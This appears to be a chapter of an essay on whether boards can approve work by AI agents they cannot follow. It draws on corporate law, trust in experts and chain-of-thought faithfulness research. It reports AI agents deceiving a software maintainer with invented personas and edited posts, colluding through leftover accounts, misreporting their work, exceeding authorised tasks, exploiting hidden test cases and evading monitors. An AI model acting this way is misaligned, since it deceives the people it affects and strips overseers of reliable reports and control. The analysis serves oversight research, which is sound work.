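Directors must understand some documents themselves rather than rely on experts to understand them. Australian law requires directors to approve the company's annual accounts and declare that, in their opinion, the accounts give a true and fair view. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the regulator sued the directors of the Centro group, which owned shopping centres in Australia and the United States. Its accounts for 2007 listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They also omitted guarantees of US$1.75 billion that one Centro company had given after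 the end of the financial year. A few months later, Centro announced that it was struggling to refinance its debts, and its share price collapsed.

The directors had good reasons to trust the accounts. Centro's finance staff had prepared them, PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited them, and nobody had warned the board of an error. Justice Middleton accepted that the directors were honest and capable, but held that they had breached their duty of care. Each director had to read the accounts, understand them and ask about anything that did not fit with what they knew about the company.

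Justice Middleton expected directors to have enough financial literacy to know that a debt due within a year is a current liability, but not to be accountants. They already knew, or should have known, that Centro had large debts falling due and had given the guarantees. Anyone who compared that knowledge with the accounts would have seen the mistake. The directors also complained about the size and complexity of their board papers. He replied that a board can control the information it receives, so it can ask for less or take longer to read it.

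*Healey* fits the idea that approvers should be judged on the part of a decision they can understand. The court blamed the directors for missing an error they could have caught using what they already knew, not for failing to check thousands of ledger entries, which they could not have done. By the same reasoning, a member of the grid operator's board who knew that one of the small blocks contained a dialysis clinic could not excuse herself by saying that the engineers had approved the list of blocks. But she would have no comparable knowledge to check the settings against.

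The Australian statute on reliance presumes that a director's reliance on an expert or employee is reasonable if she relied in good faith and assessed the advice independently, given what she knew about the company and how complex the company was. This requires more than Delaware law does. It is also hard to apply when she can't assess the advice at all. She would presumably have to assess the adviser instead, or ask somebody else to assess the advice.

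The penalties in *Healey* were light. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. It imposed no penalty on the non-executive directors beyond declaring that they had broken the law.

### Saying yes afterwards

If an agent acts without authority, the principal is not bound unless she later ratifies the act, that is, adopts it as her own. Ratification usually takes effect as if she had authorised the act from the beginning. The grid operator's board would have to decide whether to ratify if the agents had installed the new control rules overnight and then asked for its consent.

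Courts will not hold a principal to a ratification if she did not know the material facts. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, whoever claims that she ratified must also prove that she knew them. The knowledge of an agent who exceeded his authority can't count as hers, because he always knows what he did, and no principal could then ever be unaware. The law treats a government department differently, since its knowledge counts as the minister's.

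Only some of the facts relevant to a decision count as material. An earlier edition of the *Restatement*, from 1958, distinguished facts that affect what the principal is committing herself to from facts that affect only whether it is a good bargain. If an agent buys a house without permission and conceals that it comes with a large mortgage, a principal who ratifies the purchase is not bound, because she did not know what she was taking on. If she knew all the terms but didn't realise that the price was too high, she is bound. So she has to understand what the decision does, but not whether or why it was a good choice. A hidden flaw in the control rules would be hard to classify, because a board that approved the rules without knowing they could black out the city would know their terms but not what they would do.

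A principal can also choose to be bound without knowing the facts. In *Lewis v Read* (1845), an English landlord had sent bailiffs to seize a tenant's livestock for unpaid rent. He told them to take nothing from outside the tenant's farm, but they took somebody else's animals from beyond its boundary. The landlord received the money from the sale. The court held that taking the money made him liable for what the bailiffs had done only if he had known of the mistake or had chosen, without asking, to take the risk on himself.

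To take that risk, the principal has to realise that she may be missing facts, though she doesn't need to know what they are. Suppose the chair tells the board that the agents have already installed the rules, that nobody in the room can follow the settings, and that no one else has checked them. If the members still vote to adopt the rules, they can hardly say later that they were unaware of the risk. They may have a better argument that they never agreed to take it if they voted yes because the two pages seemed to explain everything.

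## Whether trust in human experts carries over to AI agents

The grid operator's board had good reasons to trust the engineers who wrote the current control rules. The engineers had worked on similar grids, and an outside consultant would have been glad to expose their mistakes. They could lose their jobs and licences, their profession obliged them to warn of danger, and colleagues could read their designs. The argument from expertise carries over to AI agents only if the same is true of the agents, or if the board can find a substitute for whatever is missing.

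### A record on similar tasks

The agents have never designed anything for the operator, so they have no track record with it. The operator can test them to build one. But past success is a reason for trust only on similar tasks, and with AI agents it is hard to know which tasks are similar.

In 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in the company's offices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the business lost money, partly because Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with newer models and a second AI agent as chief executive, the business did much better in the same offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

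The journalists may have tried harder than Anthropic's staff to fool the system, but a person who had learned to run one office shop would probably have known not to give away a games console in another. We can guess what else a competent person can do because we have known many people and seen which abilities tend to go together. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so the board should ask for results from its own grid before giving much weight to the agents' success elsewhere.

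An agent's track record also applies to only one version of its model, and a supplier can replace that model between one board meeting and the next. A human engineer rarely becomes less careful that quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, stayed within its authorised tasks better than the model before it. Later that month the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its tasks well enough.

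### Rivals who would expose a mistake

A consultant may win a client by finding a fault in the engineers' design. The operator can arrange a similar check by asking another company's AI agent to look for faults. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, want users to have several competing systems to choose from, so that they can judge each against the others. AI systems can be useful critics, as the AI reviewer was in the experiment with the two research papers.

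Rivals help less if they miss the same errors, as two copies of the same model probably would. Agents may also cooperate when nobody intended it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The agents all had the same task, which didn't require them to expose one another. The board could instead task the reviewing agent with making the design fail, and keep it apart from the designers. The board can therefore create this condition, though it may need an expert to judge whether the two models are independent.

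### Something to lose

An engineer has a reason to check her work again because she may lose her livelihood if her design blacks out a city, but an AI agent has no livelihood to lose, and the prospect of a lawsuit will not make it check again.

The company that sells the agent has something to lose, but it also has interests of its own. Dowding and Taylor describe commercial algorithms as "double agents" because they serve both the customer and the company. For example, an online shop's algorithm might steer customers towards the products with the highest markups to increase the company's profit.

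In the laboratory market for credence goods, liability had a large effect on sellers' behaviour. With AI agents it may be unclear who is liable, because one company may train a model, a second build an agent from it and a third deploy the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem", and they doubt that requiring companies to disclose information to each other solves it. After a blackout, each company could blame the others. The operator could prevent this by buying only from a supplier that agreed in advance to pay for failures, which would give people at the supplier a reason to test the agents thoroughly.

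Sanctions also remove bad experts from their jobs. AI agents have an advantage here, because a developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model, whereas dismissing one careless engineer leaves other careless engineers in place. But all the copies share the fault until someone notices it and the developer corrects it.

### Professional duties and candour

Codes of engineering ethics commonly require engineers to put public safety first and to report honestly on their work. This honesty matters especially to an approver who cannot follow the work, because most of what she knows about it comes from the engineer. AI agents belong to no profession, but their developers try to train similar habits into them and then test whether the training worked.

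Two cases from 2026 suggest that an AI agent is not necessarily more candid than an engineer who fears for her career, even though the agent has no career to protect.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard on either point. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. A board that looked only at finished work might therefore have preferred it to its predecessor.

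Neither account reports how often the model misdescribed its work, so they can't be used to compare its honesty with an engineer's. OpenAI gave up a product launch as a result of the decision, which is some evidence that a developer will act on such a finding.

In AISI's cyber security test, one agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone may read and offer to change. A human maintainer had to approve changes, so the agent invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to say yes. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited what it had posted earlier to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

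Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks it did so because it kept looking for ways to complete a hard task. But the test differed from ordinary use because AISI had allowed internet access, switched off some safety filters and given no instruction against manipulating people. In some runs, an error in the task also wrongly implied that it couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, nine of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Those 10 runs were not independent, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so they are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI is also unsure how far the agent treated the situation as fictional.

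The agent's method is more worrying for an approver than the numbers. Goldman allows that someone who cannot follow a proposal may reasonably consider how many people support it, provided the supporters are independent of each other. Here one agent had invented them all. The maintainer could at least examine the code, but the chair cannot read the settings, so if she received ten letters in favour of the new rules, she would need to find out who wrote them.

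An approver therefore cannot yet rely on AI agents to act as if they were bound by professional duties. Developers can partly substitute for those duties by training models to be candid, testing whether they are, and not releasing those that fail.

### Colleagues who can follow the work

Most board members could not read the engineers' design, but other engineers could. Similarly, Dowding and Taylor point out that airline passengers don't understand the aircraft but trust institutions that draw on the judgement of people who do.

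Dowding and Taylor use a distinction from Jenna Burrell to explain when this kind of help is available for algorithms. If a company keeps an algorithm secret, or if users lack the training to understand it, an expert with access can examine it for them. But some systems perform so many calculations, and classify things so differently from people, that even their designers can't follow them. Experts can't explain such a system's decisions even with full access to it.

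That fact about the model may not hold for what the model produces. A surgeon's colleagues can't trace the activity in her brain, but they can follow the operation. Programmers can often read code that an AI agent wrote, and the human authors in the research experiment followed the agents' papers well enough to reject them. The control rules are a harder case because the settings themselves are the product. The board could ask for a simpler design that its engineers could read, which might perform worse, though Dowding and Taylor caution that complex models are not always more accurate. So whether the agents' work has human peers depends partly on what the board asks for.

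### When the minds are not comparable

AI systems could have no human peers if they came to reason in ways that no person could follow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume that officials and citizens have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can weigh officials' reasons, contest their decisions and judge their record because both groups think in much the same way.

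To see what depends on this assumption, Rost imagines giving a superintelligent AI a limited role in government that human institutions could revoke. He supposes that the AI at least tries to do its job, and tests the arrangement on six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new theory | Its reasoning is beyond human comprehension |
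| Non-domination | Can people contest and control it? | Fails; needs new theory | Its superior ability gives it power over them, however well it behaves |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails; better design may help | Its success is a standing argument for giving it more to decide |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Fails; better design may help | Everything it does depends on a single system |
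| Accountability | Must it justify itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress | Overseers cannot evaluate its performance for themselves |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist |

Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack the tools to see how it reasons, and better tools might fix that. It is incomprehensible if people could see every step of its reasoning and still not follow it. Rost thinks we should expect a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible, but he accepts that his verdict would change if it were only opaque.

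For central banks, a good record partly makes up for people's lack of understanding, but Rost sees two obstacles to relying on an AI's record in the same way. The AI's actions could change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it.

A sceptic might say that Rost has imagined an AI system nobody can understand and then applied standards that require understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, which they would not if he had rigged them. That is a fair defence of the standards, but his conclusion about AI still depends heavily on the assumption that humans cannot understand its reasoning.

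Rost is also writing about an AI that governs, whereas the grid operator's agents only make proposals. This difference mattered in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret risk-scoring tool in sentencing, provided that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks such a line can hold as long as judges can still judge independently.

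This suggests that his conclusions also apply to an AI adviser if the approver can't assess any of its proposals and accepts them all, as Approver C does. Each proposal then takes effect just as a binding decision would.

Rost's worry about domination hardly applies to the chair, because she can assess some parts of the decision, her engineers are better than the agents at some things, and the board can stop using the agents without overpowering them.

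His point about accountability does apply. With a central bank, he says, transparency, the duty to answer questions and the threat of replacement work as independent checks, so one can be weak while the others remain strong. All three fail when the overseer can't evaluate the work. The chair can read the agents' two pages, question the agents and dismiss them. But if she can't judge the design, she can't tell whether the pages are true, the answers are good or the agents deserve dismissal. An independent test of the design would help her judge all three.

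### Tests that no surgeon could undergo

People who favour relying on AI agents can argue that agents can be tested more thoroughly than human experts. A surgeon may have performed an operation a few hundred times, on patients who differed in ways that nobody recorded. She can't repeat it on the same patient to see whether she would do the same thing again. Testers can run an AI agent on one case a thousand times, changing a single detail each time, with no memory of earlier runs carried over.

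Suppose the operator tests the new rules on 10,000 simulated failures, drawn at random from the kinds the grid will face, and none leads to a wide blackout. If the true blackout rate were above about 3 in 10,000, this result would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. By the same reasoning, forty failures without a blackout would rule out only rates above about 7 percent.

Changing one detail at a time can also expose reasons that nobody would admit to. In an experiment that Dowding and Taylor describe, researchers sent employers identical invented CVs under different names. Applicants with stereotypically white names, such as Emily and Greg, were 50 percent more likely to be invited to interview than applicants with stereotypically Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Similarly, the operator could give the agents the same grid twice, with the average incomes of two districts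 exchanged, and see whether the design changed, without understanding any of the settings. Dowding and Taylor conclude that users of opaque systems need a way to evaluate them more than an explanation of them.

Researchers can also look inside a model, but so far this helps only a little, because current methods identify individual features of the model's workings and, as Rost notes, do not explain its decisions.

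Some philosophers of medicine had already argued that tests can be a better basis for trust than explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London pointed out that doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies moods. Doctors have also adopted useless treatments because a plausible theory supported them. London thought trust in an AI system should rest on careful tests of its accuracy at a specified task.

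Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argued that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if the system is reliably correct. Evidence of reliability includes robustness tests and a history of success. They did not think this settled what a doctor should do, since she may trust a diagnosis and still have to work out which treatment is best for the patient.

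In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues suspected a double standard. People have little access to the processes behind their own decisions, yet we accept ordinary reasons from judges and doctors without asking how their brains produced them. Zerilli and colleagues thought algorithms should give the same kind of everyday reasons, and that demanding an account of their inner workings asks too much.

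The complaint is fair against anyone who demands more transparency from the agents than from the engineers. But the board also trusted the engineers because they had careers to lose and duties to the public, and because their colleagues could read their work. If the agents lack some of these, the board can consistently ask them for a much longer record or a much harder test.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) is hopeful about what AI could do for government. Expert agencies are hard for courts and the public to oversee. When the US Supreme Court was considering *Chevron*, a technical dispute about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." American law has responded by requiring agencies to keep records, disclose information and give reasons. Caputo thinks these requirements have made government slower and harder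 to understand. A recent change to one number in an air quality standard took three years and came with a 200-page preamble.

Caputo wants a "scrutable" state, whose overseers can understand it and trace its decisions to somebody responsible. He argues that AI could help by translating technical material and letting courts search enormous records cheaply. He also proposes rules that would require agencies using AI to document how they tested and monitored their systems, and would have courts defer to agencies that had audited those systems to a set standard. This resembles warranted deference, because the court relies on a checked record instead of the agency's reputation.

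Another of his rules would require a new legal process when an AI system changed enough to amend the rule it applied. A board could likewise require its supplier to ask for consent again before replacing the model.

Caputo thinks progress in AI safety research may eventually let overseers verify the substance of decisions in ways that are impossible with human officials, though he calls this speculative. His nearer-term proposal also has a difficulty, because a court that used an AI system to understand an agency's records would need grounds to trust that system. Without those grounds, the court would only be relying on a different expert.

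### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

These tests require someone who knows what a good result looks like. The board also wants to rely on the agents when nobody knows this, such as during a kind of failure the grid has never had.

A good record can come from the wrong method. Dowding and Taylor imagine a system that seems to have learned that someone likes action films, when it has learned that she picks films whose pictures show flames, smoke or damaged buildings. Its recommendations will be good as long as it chooses mostly among action films, but it might offer her a documentary about house fires.

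In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a similar case in medicine. Researchers had trained computer systems on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have endangered their lives.

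An agent may also do well on a test by exploiting it. METR tried to estimate the longest task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the model found shortcuts to the right answers, such as hidden test cases, so often that METR could not produce a clean score. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Control rules that agents tuned in a simulator could likewise score well because of a mistake in the simulator.

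Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass the tests.

More tests of the same kind would not remove this doubt. Suppose the odds are 19 to 1 that the agents pursue the board's aims and not just a high score. If both kinds of agent would pass every test in the simulator, the odds are still 19 to 1 after 10,000 passes. Only a test that the two kinds pass at different rates can change the odds. The operator might hide cases with known answers among the agents' ordinary work. If agents that pursue the board's aims pass 95 percent of these cases and agents that pursue only a high score pass 50 percent, five passes in a row raise the odds to about 470 to 1. It is difficult, however, to disguise the cases well enough that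 the agents cannot tell them from ordinary work.

Human experts can also behave differently when nobody is watching, but their colleagues know from experience how people cut corners and where to look for signs of it. They also have some idea of who is likely to stay careful when alone. This is another way trust depends on the parity of minds that Rost describes.

Many tasks go unchecked only because checking them is expensive. After the agents finish a thousand small jobs, the operator could choose fifty at random and pay engineers to examine those thoroughly. The agents could not have prepared those fifty for inspection, because nobody had chosen them until the work was done. The results would be good evidence about the other 950.

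If nobody can check any task of a certain kind, the operator can't check a sample of them. It can only assume that the agents do as well on those tasks as on others, and the vending business gives reason to doubt that assumption. A test could reveal the heatwave flaw if somebody thought to simulate hot weather and a lost line together. Until then, a long record of success in other conditions gives the board little reason to think the rules would work when both happen at once.

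## Whether an AI agent's explanation reports its real reasons

Nearly everything the chair of the grid operator's board knows about the new control rules comes from two pages the agents wrote. Text that reads like an explanation can serve other purposes, so she can't safely assume that these pages give the agents' actual reasons for choosing the design.

### Three things an explanation can be

Suppose the operator also uses an AI agent to choose between firms bidding to cut back trees near its power lines. The agent rejects one bid and writes that the firm has no liability insurance. This sentence may be a justification, which gives reasons that would support the decision, or a causal report, which states what produced it. It may also be a case for approval, which the agent wrote because it was likely to persuade the operator to approve the decision.

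Suppose an AI agent tells a manager that it rejected a firm's bid because the firm is uninsured. If that is true, the explanation could justify the rejection, report its actual cause and convince the manager, all at once. But suppose the agent tends to favour whichever bid comes first in the file, and this one came last. The missing insurance would still justify the rejection without having caused it, and the agent might have found some other fault with an insured firm whose bid came last.

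Lumbroso describes a case for approval as output that looks like an explanation but is "calibrated for approval rather than truth". In his example, a coding agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The same words could be an honest account or a gloss meant to prevent further questions. A case for approval need not contain a falsehood, since an agent that had learned what boards like to read could write two accurate pages about blackouts and leave out the dialysis clinic.

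Sometimes a justification is all an approver needs, because the stated reasons settle the matter and someone can check them. A mathematician can accept a proof regardless of how its author found it, because the proof contains everything needed to establish the theorem. If company policy bars uninsured firms and the manager confirms that a firm is uninsured, rejecting it is correct, whatever led the agent to do so.

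The reasons in the agents' two pages are not enough to judge the design by. Cutting off small blocks sooner counts in its favour, but a flawed design could do the same. The chair relies on the agents to have weighed everything the pages omit, so she needs to know what they actually weighed.

An approver also needs a report of what caused an agent's decision to predict what it will do next. A manager who believes the agent rejects firms for lacking insurance will expect it to accept an insured firm next month, and he will be wrong if its decisions depend on the order of the bids. Courts face a related question when they ask whether a minister actually acted on the reasons officials drafted for him.

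### Planting a hint

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the agent's decision. Researchers usually cannot observe those factors directly, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. That reasoning is usually the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering.

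Miles Turpin and colleagues obtained an early result of this kind in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased models, for instance by arranging the answers in the worked examples in a pattern of positions or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their reasoning didn't mention the influence. The agent that favours the first bid in the file would be a practical example of the same failure.

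*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, tested whether models trained to write long chains of thought acknowledge the hints they use. The researchers added six kinds of hint to exam-style questions from two standard sets. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length isn't a sign of candour.

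In another Anthropic experiment, closer to the chair's situation, models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. If the agents' design exploited a mistake in the simulator, their explanation might not mention it.

Sometimes a model's text contradicts its behaviour. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question and then gave the hinted answer.

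### What twelve more models did

Young ran the hint test on 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models from nine families. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in about 70 percent of them, according to the AI judge he mainly relied on. Individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Larger models were not consistently more likely to acknowledge the hint than smaller ones.

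These rates are higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored about 75 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. So neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

The results also depend on who judges the cases. Young scored the same cases with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other AI models.

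| Content of the hint | Hint acknowledged, main judge | Hint acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags label this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

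The professor hint has nearly the worst result under the main judge and the best under the phrase search. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as acknowledgement. The main judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search needed only a mention of the professor. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but presents his answer as independently reached would pass the phrase search and could fail the main judge's test.

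By the main judge's ratings, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. If agents at work behave the same way, an approver would learn of alarming influences but not ordinary ones, such as the order of the bids.

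Approvers often read only an agent's final answer, and Young found the largest gap between these answers and the chains of thought that preceded them. Counting keywords, he found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the answers are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. Either way, the chair's two pages resemble a final answer, so she might learn more from the text the agents wrote while they worked.

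### Leaving something out

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer comes from an enormous number of parallel calculations, and any written explanation must omit most of them. A chain of thought might therefore leave out the hint and still truthfully describe other reasoning that contributed to the answer.

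The researchers replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their settings this changed the answer more than 20 percent of the time, and in one it did so about 60 percent of the time. In those cases the reasoning had helped produce the answer. They also gave models a question without the hint, together with reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint. The hinted answer became more likely even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence.

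Asking repeatedly sometimes got a model to mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small model Gemma 3 mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts in nearly 90 percent of cases. Two other small models did so in less than 50 percent. When the hint was a hidden tag or visual marker, further attempts hardly helped any of the three.

The evidence is weaker because most of the models were small and the AI judge used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31 percent of those that Zaman and Srivastava had found by hand. However, they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the main comparisons using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

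There is a good case that a chain of thought can be informative without being complete, but it doesn't help an approver much if it omits the factor that decided the matter. A manager who doesn't know that the agent favours whichever bid is listed first will make the same mistake whether the agent invented a reason or truthfully reported a minor one. If he asked for 16 explanations and only one mentioned the order of the bids, he would need some other way to find out which was right.

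Hints are also artificial, since the operator doesn't put professors' opinions in the agents' instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and supports it with different reasoning each time.

### Predicting the next answer

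Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint gives researchers nothing to measure. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose testing explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If an agent explains that it rejected a firm's bid because the firm lacked insurance, a reader should be able to predict what the agent would do with the same bid from an insured firm.

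They gave a model a short description of, say, a heart patient, and recorded its diagnosis and its explanation. They then described a second patient who differed in one or two respects, and had another AI model predict the first model's diagnosis, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

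For example, if predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30 percent. An explanation that makes predictions worse gets a negative score.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, explanations produced between 11 and 37 percent of the possible improvement. Some models answered inconsistently, which made perfect scores impossible. But Mayne and colleagues measured this inconsistency in two models and found that it accounted for less than half of their shortfall.

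They also tested whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much, by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Predictions improved less, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points on the same measure. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain a little information about its decisions that an outsider can't work out from the question and answer.

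Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle, though a respectable justification, was probably not the cause of the first choice.

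These results are averages over cases in which the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues caution that averages may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and they don't know whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasons.

The predictors in that study were also AI models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer new questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent without explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance in a study of that size, but their confidence rose much more. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question.

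Developers could train models to do better on such tests. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training models to give explanations that let a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. This seems a better goal than training models to mention planted hints, which Zaman and Srivastava warn could reward mentioning hints instead of reporting real influences. Still, models would learn to explain well on the kinds of questions used in training, which are unlikely to include new control rules for a grid.

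### Reading the agents' working

An explanation can reveal misbehaviour even if it doesn't fully report what caused a decision. For example, a bank's investigator doesn't need to know everything a clerk was thinking if the clerk's notes include a plan to move the money. "Monitorability" is researchers' term for how well a reader, usually another AI system, can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer).

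*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be revealing. First, nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

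Models that exploited flaws in their tests have often written openly that they were doing so. But their written reasoning may be incomplete. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and leave the rest unwritten, and some harmful actions need little reasoning at all.

The chain of thought is also less likely than a final answer to be shaped to win approval. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the answer, not the reasoning, so training doesn't directly favor reasoning that looks good. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers might start to reward reasoning that looks safe, or show it to people whose ratings later shape the training. Even publishing the reasoning could create pressure to make it look good, so they make no recommendation on whether developers should publish it. If approvers came to rely on an agent's chain of thought, the operator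 would have to make sure that nobody trained the agent on the approvers' reactions to it.

Korbak and colleagues also worried about new designs that let models reason further without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, in GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts were alarmed, less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

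When it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes Astra's model card as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

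OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But an agent may misbehave less often and also leave less evidence when it does. For an approver, a chain of thought that shows no misbehavior is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it was with the earlier model. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

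### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

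Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices and instead infer a plausible cause. As evidence, they showed that outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to guess the same causes that participants reported. Models may do slightly better than people by this standard, since their own explanations helped predictors a little more than an outside model's did, but the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

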